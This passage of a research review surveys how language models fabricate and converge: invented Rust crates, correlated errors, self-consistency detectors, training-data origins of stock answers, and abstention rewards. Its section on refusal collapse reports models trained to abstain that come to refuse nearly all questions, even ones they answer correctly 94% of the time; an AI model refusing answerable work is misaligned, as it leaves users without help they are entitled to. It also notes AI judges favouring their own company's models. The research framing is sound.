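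When asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, many of the answering models often said that it did not. But when the questions included a fifth option, "this question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist," they chose it much less often. All 13 models date from 2023 to mid-2024. Some newer models reject false premises more readily, so the match rates may not hold for them.

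### Invented package names

In programming, researchers can test for false names that models produce themselves. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues studied Python and JavaScript packages that models recommended but nobody had published. An attacker who publishes harmful code under one of these names can reach more people if several models produce the same name.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, studied overlap between models in Rust, a less common language whose packages are called crates. They collected 2,794 programming tasks, had models from six families write the code, and checked every crate name in it against a list of existing crates. About 22% of the names were not on the list.

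Many of these names were not inventions. "Thread", for example, is a real part of Rust's standard library, which the code wrongly treated as a separate package. Zheng and colleagues therefore analysed such misplaced modules separately from the other false names:

| | Misplaced modules | Other false names |
|---|---|---|
| Names that more than one model produced | 55% | 25% |
| Average overlap between two models' lists | 0.44 | 0.16 |

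As with words in poems, the overlap is the number of shared names divided by the number of different names on the two lists combined. For lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.16 means that about 28% of the names on each list also appear on the other, and 0.44 means about 61%. The second column is the better guide to shared fabrication. Most invented names came from only one model, but a quarter came from more than one, far more than if models strung letters together at random.

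Even the 25% may be too high. Five of the ten most frequent false names look like ordinary Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as "trefcell" for RefCell and "tu32" for u32. The extraction software seems more likely than the models to have added the "t". Such a fault would affect all models alike and make their errors look more similar than they were.

Models can produce the same false name independently, because most false names are close to real ones and two models can make the same small error in the same real name. Outside the misplaced modules, 86% of false references were within five single-character changes of an existing crate. In about a third, the only or main difference may have been a missing hyphen, as in "httpresponse" for "http-response". Of the false names that came up more than ten times, 39% had a clear counterpart on another platform, such as "queryparser", which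 comes from Python.

Overlap may differ in other languages. According to Zheng and colleagues, earlier research on Python and JavaScript found that nearly half of the false names were six or more changes away from a real one. The immediate security risk also differs. Mentioning a package in a Rust program isn't enough to download it; the programmer or a coding assistant must also list it in a separate file.

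### Shared mistakes in multiple-choice tests

Much larger datasets exist for multiple-choice tests. These show how often models' errors coincide, although they measure mistakes in general and the models don't invent the false options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers from two leaderboards. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Leaving out correct answers matters because two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

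| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement expected from random errors | 33% | 13% |
| Observed agreement when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |

(The second leaderboard has a lower chance level because most of its questions have ten options.)

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the analysis controlled for these shared features. On HELM, the fitted formula predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of their joint errors, rising to 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the predicted rise is smaller, from 40% to 45%.

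One explanation is that the best models were trained on increasingly similar material. Another is that accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong, and those questions may have one especially tempting false option, whereas weaker models also make basic errors that are spread across all the options. A third is that some official answers are wrong, in which case two good models can both answer correctly and be marked wrong. The comparison of model pairs doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it does not prove that better models share more false beliefs.

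A second model may not provide an independent check on the first, even if it comes from a different company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. For a Llama model that handles images and the language-only Llama model it was based on, the figure was 97%.

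Shared errors also distort tests that use a model as the judge, because the judge marks a false answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers did not match the judge's own. A fabrication rate measured by an AI judge without reference answers could be too low for the same reason.

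Open-ended questions would give better evidence about fabrication. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people label 17 models' answers to 827 Arabic questions, partly to find out which kinds of question are difficult for many models. But they tried many of the candidate questions on models beforehand and kept the ones that produced hallucinations. This selection makes the test demanding, but it also makes models likely to fail on the same questions. Two models can also fail on the same question by inventing completely different things.

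### Taking a vote

If models fabricated independently, their false answers would rarely match, so a majority vote would remove most fabrications. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tried majority voting on 305 four-choice questions with 15 models that could not search the web.

| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
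| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| Questions that at least one model got right | 98.4% |

If each model independently had a 74.6% chance of answering each question correctly, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote did far worse because some questions misled many models at once. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

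The 87% is not directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. If two models fail on a question and pick at random among three wrong options, they agree a third of the time, but the more popular wrong option receives two thirds of their answers on average. So if the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, its chance level is well above a third.

Poor questions explain some of the shared failures. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models did not have or a ruling issued after their training. Others had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". But there were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, so these faults cannot account for most of the errors.

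The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Polling all the models would usually help someone who doesn't know which is best for Colombian law, but someone who does know would get worse results by giving weak models equal weight.

Agreement between just two models is also some evidence that an answer is correct, but weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions, both right on 70% and both wrong on 10%. The next table shows how often an answer they agree on would be false if each question has one right answer and three wrong ones.

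| Assumption about errors | Agreed answers that are false |
|---|---|
| The models err on different questions as often as chance allows, and pick wrong options at random | 2.0% |
| Both are wrong on 10% of questions, and pick wrong options at random | 4.5% |
| Both are wrong on 10% of questions, and agree on 60% of them | 7.9% |

In the last case, checking with the second model cuts the error rate from 20% to 7.9%, but a user who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect 2%. Invented names that rarely match between models, like most of the false crate names, are easier to catch this way.

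### Semantic entropy

A cheaper check is to ask one model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues' method for doing this, semantic entropy, relies on the idea that a model without the fact will give a different answer each time. It works in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, say ten, at a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
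3. Calculate each group's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares and flag the question if the result is above a chosen threshold.

If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 nats to the entropy, for a total of 1.03. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The table compares this total with other results.

| Ten answers | Entropy in nats | Effective number of answers |
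|---|---|---|
| All different | 2.30 | 10 |
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Groups of 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| All the same and true | 0 | 1 |
| All the same and false | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show the method's weakness, which is that ten identical false answers get the same score as ten identical true ones, so both look certain. Sampling more answers or grouping them better would not fix this, because the answers contain no disagreement to measure.

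Training that narrows a model's answers can therefore make the method fail. In the earlier example of five invented author names, the entropy is 1.36 nats. A preference for familiar text might raise the probabilities to the power of 3, which would reduce the entropy to 0.35 nats. A detector with a threshold of 1 nat would then miss the fabrications.

### How common are repeated errors?

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four small models questions from three trivia and factual datasets, repeating each question three times. They counted an error as repeated if all three answers were wrong and at least two of them matched. For example, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but he plays football. It gave three different wrong answers when asked who composed "The Mission", so that error did not count as repeated.

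Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of the errors by Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the dataset, and 62% to 67% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. The share was 65% to 77% for LLaDA and 16% to 30% for Dream. These last two are diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

Whether a wrong answer is repeated depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. LLaDA repeated its error on 181 of these while Dream's answers varied, and Dream repeated its error on 17 while LLaDA's answers varied. Both repeated an error on only 67. One model may therefore keep giving the same false answer to a question that another answers differently each time, which is a reason to ask a second model even when the first seems certain.

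Darshan and colleagues measured how well disagreement among the three answers separated errors from correct answers. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen error shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.96 for varying errors but 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated ones. In the worst cases, repeated errors tended to show less disagreement than correct answers.

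This contrast is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges, because it uses agreement both to define repeated errors and to detect them. The gap between the two kinds of error was 0.35 to 0.46 on this measure, but only 0.08 to 0.29 when the researchers compared the wording or embeddings of the full responses. Those comparisons still use the same three responses, so they are not fully independent either.

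A stricter test used only the way a diffusion model filled in the blanks for a single answer. Repeated errors were still harder to detect, by about 0.09 to 0.12 for LLaDA. The gaps for Dream were in the same direction, but only one of the three was statistically significant.

Researchers can also find repeated errors by changing the prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) shuffled the answer options or the examples in the prompt, or reworded the question, and checked whether 16 older models still chose the same option. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, persisted, while errors on the medical test Med-HALT changed much more often. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% on Med-HALT regardless of the order of the options, but its answers to about 60% of the questions changed with the order.

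The same paper tested four detection methods on three datasets and concluded that they detect consistency rather than correctness. Average detection scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset, and between right and wrong answers in 6. The evidence supports the conclusion much better on TruthfulQA, where repeated errors dominate and none of the four methods separated right answers from wrong ones, than on the other two datasets.

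*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, reports that for 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions, all ten answers were classed as having the same meaning. This figure includes true answers as well as false ones, so it is not a rate of repeated errors. The main method grouped answers by the pairs of letters they shared, not by meaning, while grouping by embeddings gave 79%.

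The models also differed widely. On 200 of the questions, the share with a single cluster of answers was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for a Tulu 3 model. Liu attributes the sameness mainly to preference training, but its strength clearly varies among post-trained models.

Some of the preprint's figures are hard to reconcile. With answers of up to 200 tokens, one experiment gives 8% and another gives 33.5%, though they used different numbers of questions. The preprint also reports that the share of single clusters rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required to group two answers rises from 0.3 to 0.5. That share should fall, because a stricter requirement can only split groups. The 40% is best treated as a rough result for one setup.

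| Study | What counts as repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darshan and colleagues | At least two of three wrong answers match | 16% to 77% of errors |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Two versions of the prompt give the same wrong option at least 80% of the time | Most errors on TruthfulQA, fewer on Med-HALT |
| Liu | Ten answers, true or false, form one cluster | 40% of questions in the main experiment, 0.5% to 28.5% across models |

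The three studies all support the point that a detector can work well on average and still miss a large group of errors, but they don't support a single rate. TruthfulQA also exaggerates one cause of repetition, because many of its false answers are popular misconceptions that models may have copied from training text instead of inventing.

Some signals of error remain when all the answers agree. Liu measured the entropy of the model's choice of each token, which can stay above zero even if every answer is the same. On questions with a single cluster, this entropy detected wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.60, slightly better than guessing. In the single-answer test by Darshan and colleagues, the AUC for repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79.

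Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose adding small random changes to the numbers that represent the question inside the model and measuring how much the gradient changes. The gradient is the adjustment that training on the answer would make to the model's parameters. They hypothesise that it changes little for a well-supported fact, which rests on many examples, and much more for a repeated error, which rests on a few memorised patterns. They report that the method detects confident errors better than entropy does. It requires access to the model's parameters, so people who use a commercial chatbot cannot apply it themselves.

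## Tracing both tendencies to training data and model internals

Counting outputs shows that models converge on rivers and oaks, but doesn't explain why. To find out, researchers can search a model's training data, compare versions saved at successive stages of training, or interfere with the model while it answers. Most of the evidence comes from open models such as Olmo 3 and Tulu 3.

### Elias and the lighthouse

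In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five bare requests for a story, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small reasoning version of Olmo. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, which produced 20,000 stories and 12.8 million words.

A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, the word "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Of Claude's stories, 56% had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". At least one of 11 words, which also included the names Mara and Elara and jobs such as clockmaker and librarian, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno considered only words that at least two of the four models used, which guaranteed some overlap between models but did not affect how often each word appeared.

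They then looked for a source of these words. The table gives the frequency of six of them per million words of text.

| Word | The models' stories | Published novels | Web fiction | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
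| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

The 2,700 novels date from 2007 to 2021. The models used "Elias" about 900 times as often as the novelists did, but "mayor" only seven times as often, so some of the 11 words are much stranger choices than others. Amateur writers on Reddit used the words about as often as the novelists did.

The figures for web fiction may be too low. Hamilton and Mimno trained a classifier to find fiction in Olmo 3's web text, and its test scores imply that it wrongly accepted about a third of nonfiction passages. Including nonfiction lowers the measured rates. But even if web fiction actually used "Elias" ten times as often as the table shows, the models' rate would still be 60 times higher.

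Olmo 3's post-training data come closest, but only about 3.8% of the 78,958 stories in them contain any of the 11 words. The share rises by stage, from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. (The counts for the three stages add up to 3,010, but the paper's text gives 3,053.) Most of the stories come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, where the share is 2.6%, but it reaches 20.4% in one dataset of instruction-following tasks.

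These counts rule out the simplest explanation, that models use the words about as often as they appear in the training text, but the training text could still be the cause. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about characters from games and cartoons, and a model learns which kind of story follows which kind of request. For a request as open as "Write a story", what matters is how common lighthouse stories are among responses to similar requests. That share could be well above 3.8%, since the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction.

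Preference data could also have more influence than their size suggests. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answer in each pair. DPO would favour lighthouses even if few accepted stories had them, as long as fewer rejected stories did. The reward formula implies that, with β at 0.05, a model that used the words in 10.9% of its stories would need an extra reward of only about 0.2 to reach 88%.

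Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which many of the other stories contain, and so towards the harmless lighthouse keeper. Testing this would require retraining Olmo 3 with different stories to see whether Elias disappears, but they did not retrain any model. They also think that all current models probably learned from the same preference data, but outsiders can't check this for the three commercial models.

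Parikh traced one word, "serendipity", in a similar way. When asked 200 times to pick a word, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never chose it. After training on example answers, the model gave the word in 14% of replies, more often than any other word. The share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Only 395 of the 2.15 million example answers contain the word, but some of them involve a made-up tool that returns a random word, most often "serendipity". A word that is rare in the training data may therefore become a common answer if it appears in a relevant context. The link is only a correlation, though, and two smaller models never gave the word in 50 attempts at any training stage.

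### Which stage narrows the answers?

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training. Liu, Parikh, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used such copies in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to find out when answers become more alike.

| Study and model | Measure | Base model | After example answers | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
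| Liu, Zephyr | Questions with a single cluster of answers | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | No such stage |
| Liu, Tulu 3 | Questions with a single cluster of answers | 0% | 0% | Not measured separately | 0.5% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think | Variety left | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety left | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Parikh, Olmo 3.1 32B | Answers that match the most common answer of 105 models | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
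| Parikh, Tulu 3 8B | Answers that match the most common answer of 105 models | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The evidence for Liu's claim that DPO causes convergence is weak. The test had only 200 questions, so when the share of questions with a single cluster of answers rose from 1.5% to 4.0% for Zephyr, that was a change from three questions to eight. The average number of clusters among ten answers fell about as much with training on example answers (from 9.28 to 8.63) as with DPO (to 8.01). The entropy of individual token choices is better support for Liu's claim, since it fell by 0.12 nats with the example answers and by 0.28 with DPO. Under Tulu 3's recipe, only one question ended up with a single cluster, and the later stages restored most of the variety that the example answers had removed.

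Liu found a much larger effect in Qwen3-14B. Its base version averaged 9.26 clusters, and its post-trained version averaged 3.58. Qwen's developers have not published the versions in between, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused the drop.

Karouzos and colleagues studied two versions of one base model, Olmo 3 7B. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version, whose outputs had already become less varied, and was trained on another 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. For 15 tasks, they collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were.

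The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety at the first stage and almost none afterwards. The Instruct version's extra examples restored about two fifths of that loss, but DPO then removed most of that gain. Both versions ended with about a third of the original variety. Other versions, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% on average.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data determines the loss of variety. The results fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because the two paths also differed in starting point and answer format. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* offers a plausible mechanism. It reports that training on examples moves the variety of a model's outputs towards that of the examples, whether the model starts out too uniform or too varied. A model that learns from two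 repetitive teachers should therefore become repetitive.

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, and losing those is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with only correct answers, on tasks where answers can be checked. They found that 83% of the drop in variety remained on one instruction-following test and 38% on a set of short programming problems.

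Post-training reduced variety even in stories, which have no wrong answers to remove. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both post-trained versions. An AI judge still preferred the post-trained stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Vocabulary became more varied while content became more alike, so counting distinct words would not have shown this loss of variety.

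### What the base model already favours

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training reveals a sameness that the base model already has. They first tested Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, in two sizes each, after every stage of post-training. For most of 100 open-ended requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.7 once it had been trained on example answers, and later stages increased the similarity only a little. This is weak support by itself, because the comparison left out the base models and Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities of about 0.7 even between answers with different ideas.

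Fortier and colleagues' training experiment is more informative. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general example answers and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model a format, "[topic] is a [image]", but none of them concerned time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When asked for metaphors about these five topics, the model still produced one image clearly more often than any other for four of them.

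The researchers then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic. The effect depended on how often the model had used that image before:

| Image in the added metaphor | Share of later answers that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48% to 92% |
| The model's sixth most common image | 1% to 12% |
| A food the model had never used for the topic | No lasting effect |

For example, one added metaphor compared time to a sandwich. After this training, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and did not adopt the sandwich metaphor.

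A follow-up by Fortier and colleagues shows that their conclusion, that example answers can amplify convergence but not introduce it, is too strong. The model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when they included five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of a training set of about 1,000 examples. Post-training data for real chatbots can easily repeat an idea that often, as Olmo 3's thousands of stories with lighthouse words show. Elias could therefore have come from post-training even if the river did not.

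Fortier and colleagues also tested base models. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama's base model produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, the model produced a river 87% of the time. With the same opening, Olmo 3's base model produced a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3's 76% of the time. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

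This is the best evidence that convergence can exist before post-training, but it doesn't show where the base models got it. Recent web text contains many chatbot answers, and a phrase like "Happy to help" may prompt a base model to imitate them. In that case, the favourite images could come from the post-training of earlier chatbots. Fortier and colleagues did not search the base models' training text. They found that the favourite image sometimes changed between the base model and the finished chatbot, so later training can affect it.

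Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern with random numbers. They tested Olmo 2 and Tulu 3 on tasks such as picking a digit from 0 to 9, each with 100 lead-ins, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to more formal ones. The base models' answers depended heavily on the wording. One lead-in produced mostly 7s, for example, and another mostly 1s. After training on example answers, all 100 lead-ins gave nearly the same mix of numbers, close to a mix that one of them had already produced in the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning then made the most common numbers even more common.

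Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid that crystallises around a seed. However, they identified the seed afterwards by choosing the closest match among 100 candidate lead-ins, and for a task with only ten possible answers, at least one of them is likely to match fairly closely by chance. A seed from one model family also predicted the other family's answers, which is more impressive. They found no seed among the 100 lead-ins for colour names or one-word metaphors about time.

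Parikh helps reconcile the two accounts by reading probabilities directly, because base models do not follow instructions well. For each one-word category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers from the 105 models and checked how several base models ranked them. The base models put the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, training on example answers did not change how often the favourite ranked first, but raised its share of those answers' combined probability from 44% to 58%.

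The answer that dominates after training on example answers is often the one the base model already ranked first, and the training makes it more dominant. But in about a third of categories the base model ranked another answer first, and some answers, such as "serendipity" in Olmo 3.1, appeared only after this training. The comparisons cover only a few open models, so it is uncertain how far this applies to the largest commercial ones.

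### When a wrong association wins

A strong association can also produce a false answer. Hu and colleagues found that models may follow such an association even when the prompt rules it out and they know the relevant facts. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the words in the prompt that cause this.

In an example from Tong and colleagues, a model has to say whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no connection with an act called All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, which was wrong because he did have a connection with the All-Stars. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label is more strongly associated with Clapton than with Stewart in the training text, even though both men recorded for it.

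A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. Tong and colleagues replaced the numbers for one keyword with the average for the whole vocabulary, which removed the keyword's meaning but left the rest of the prompt unchanged. This often changed the model's relative preference for the two names considerably. The average change was 0.45 when the original answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right, so heavy reliance on one word is not in itself a sign of error. However, pairs of keywords favoured opposite names more often when the answer was wrong (19.3% of cases) than when it was right (13.7%).

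To test whether frequency causes such errors, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three small models on facts about them. The two people in each pair shared most of the facts, but the training text repeated one shared fact more often for one person than for the other. As this imbalance grew, all three models increasingly favoured the person linked to the fact more often. On the study's preference scale, the effect rose from 0.01 to 0.56 for Ministral 3, but only from 0.00 to 0.06 for Llama 3.2. Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is direct evidence that repetition alone can shift a model's answer.

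They also used the idea to detect errors. Their test removes the most influential keyword and measures how the model's response changes. If a misleading word caused a wrong answer, removing it often produces the right one, whereas if the original answer was right, the model tends to become uncertain. A classifier uses these changes to judge the original answer. The table shows how well this and some other methods detected errors by Llama 3.1 8B, measured by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing.

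| Method | Scientist questions where the model knew the facts | All scientist questions | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing keywords | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Best method that reads the model's internal activity | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Semantic entropy did little better than guessing on the scientist questions, as one would expect if the model often repeats its errors. Removing keywords was weaker on mathematics, where an error can occur at any of several steps. This method also requires access to the model's parameters and many extra runs per question.

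Other researchers have had more success detecting errors from a model's internal activity. Liu cites two methods that do this in a single run, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90 on other tests. Internal activity can therefore differ between right and wrong answers even when the text gives no hint of doubt. But a detector's success doesn't show that the model uses that difference. Experiments that change something and observe the answer, as Tong and colleagues did with keywords and training text, are better evidence of a cause.

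Competing associations probably explain only a minority of errors on ordinary factual questions. Tong and colleagues sorted errors into four types by testing the model's knowledge separately and repeating the questions:

| Type of error | Scientist questions | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | 43% | 37% |
| The model has learned something false | 5% | 48% |
| Another association wins | 35% | 11% |
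| The answer changes from one attempt to the next | 15% | 2% |

The scientist questions come from a test that Hu and colleagues designed to set up misleading associations, so the trivia column is a better guide to ordinary use. The labels are rough, because even on questions where the model had shown that it knew the facts, the method attributed 15% of errors to missing knowledge.

Many of these errors, such as picking Clapton from two given names, are ordinary mistakes rather than fabrications. Invented details, such as the titles of nonexistent dissertations, belong mainly in the first row of the table, which covers cases where the model has no fact to retrieve.

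### One cause or two?

Both tendencies might arise because models tend to produce likely text. A model might answer "river" because that is a likely metaphor and "Clapton" because that is a likely name, with nothing steering it toward an original metaphor or a true answer. The experiment with fictional people and the base models' ranking of one-word answers both fit this explanation.

But how likely an answer is must depend on the request as well as on how often the word appears in the training text. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, more repetition made an answer more likely, but frequency explains much less about convergence. "Serendipity" was the word the models gave most often, yet it ranked 113th of their 122 answers by frequency in ordinary text. Parikh found that models tended to give common words more often within a category (average correlation 0.30). Across categories, how strongly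 one answer dominated was almost unrelated to how common the word was (correlation 0.08). "Elias" is rare in every source that Hamilton and Mimno searched.

Errors and sameness can also change independently. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, accuracy on six tasks fell by 8% to 32%, but on most tasks the answers were no more varied than before. Post-training raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56% to 93% while removing most of the variety. These are ordinary errors, not fabrications, but the results make it unlikely that one cause controls both accuracy and variety.

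A two-part explanation fits better. Fabrication begins with a missing fact or a misleading association, while convergence begins with preferences for certain answers, which the base model learned or post-training added. Post-training then makes the most likely answers more frequent, whether they are true, false or unoriginal. The two tendencies would overlap when a model repeats the same error.

Researchers could test this explanation by asking a model, after each stage of its training, who wrote each of several nonexistent reports. If the explanation is right, the invented names will match more often after post-training, even if the model invents names just as often as before. None of the stage comparisons described here measured both how often the model invented a name and how often the invented names matched.

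## Experiments in reducing fabrication

If a model invents details because it lacks facts, a developer can train it to say that it doesn't know, give it documents that contain the facts, check the finished text, or look for signs of error inside the model. Most published trials of these remedies use open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are cheap to retrain, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

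### Rewarding abstention

In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this scheme to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Each model made several attempts at each question, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. An abstention scores above the average when the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, and below it when the group has more correct ones.

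With documents to consult, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model also improved on three question sets that the researchers had not used in training. On HotpotQA, for example, where each question requires combining two facts, wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9%. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

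An older method carried over much less well. It trains the model on example answers, with "I don't know" as the answer to any question the model failed in all 256 attempts. After this training, Llama abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the points for abstaining:

| Points for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
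|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and about one right answer per 100 questions. Going from 0 to 0.5 removed only 3.6 more wrong answers, along with 6.1 right ones.

### Models that refuse everything

Other researchers have had worse results with similar rewards. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1 caused excessive abstention early in training, from which the model did not recover. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), Granite 3.3 2B went from almost never abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions to always abstaining as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3. Qwen3 4B did better, abstaining on 41% of questions at the highest setting, while its wrong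 answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, the training failed because the model said "I don't know" so rarely that the reward had little to reinforce.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the collapse. If many training questions are too hard, so that answering loses points on average, training lowers the probability of answering, p. The model uses shared parameters to decide whether to answer, so p also falls for easy questions. The training signal for this decision is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The KL penalty, which should pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour, contains the same factor, so it weakens too.

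The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000. A developer might miss such a collapse because refusing every question scores zero, which is better than a negative average.

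A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and began to recover only after about 6,000 steps. However, Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering would lose points, and they made the model signal its decision in the first token of every reply. They did not test refusals in ordinary prose.

They suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided the collapse because answering probably earned points on average in their training data. That may not be the whole explanation. Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B initially got 48.1% of the CRAG test questions wrong and 30.6% right, yet after training it still answered about a third of them. A model therefore doesn't always learn to refuse every question when answering loses points on average.

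Raising the penalty can also have less effect than a developer intends. A common training method divides the scores in each group of attempts by their standard deviation. If one attempt out of eight is a wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, the wrong answer receives −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 9. So once the model rarely answers, the effective confidence threshold for answering is 50% rather than the 90% that a penalty of 9 should produce.

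One proposed alternative adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Abstaining earns 1 − p minus a correction, where p is the estimated chance that an earlier version of the model would answer that question correctly. The correction changes during training if the model abstains too much or too little.

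### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can instead have the model answer every question and state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

c − (q − c)²

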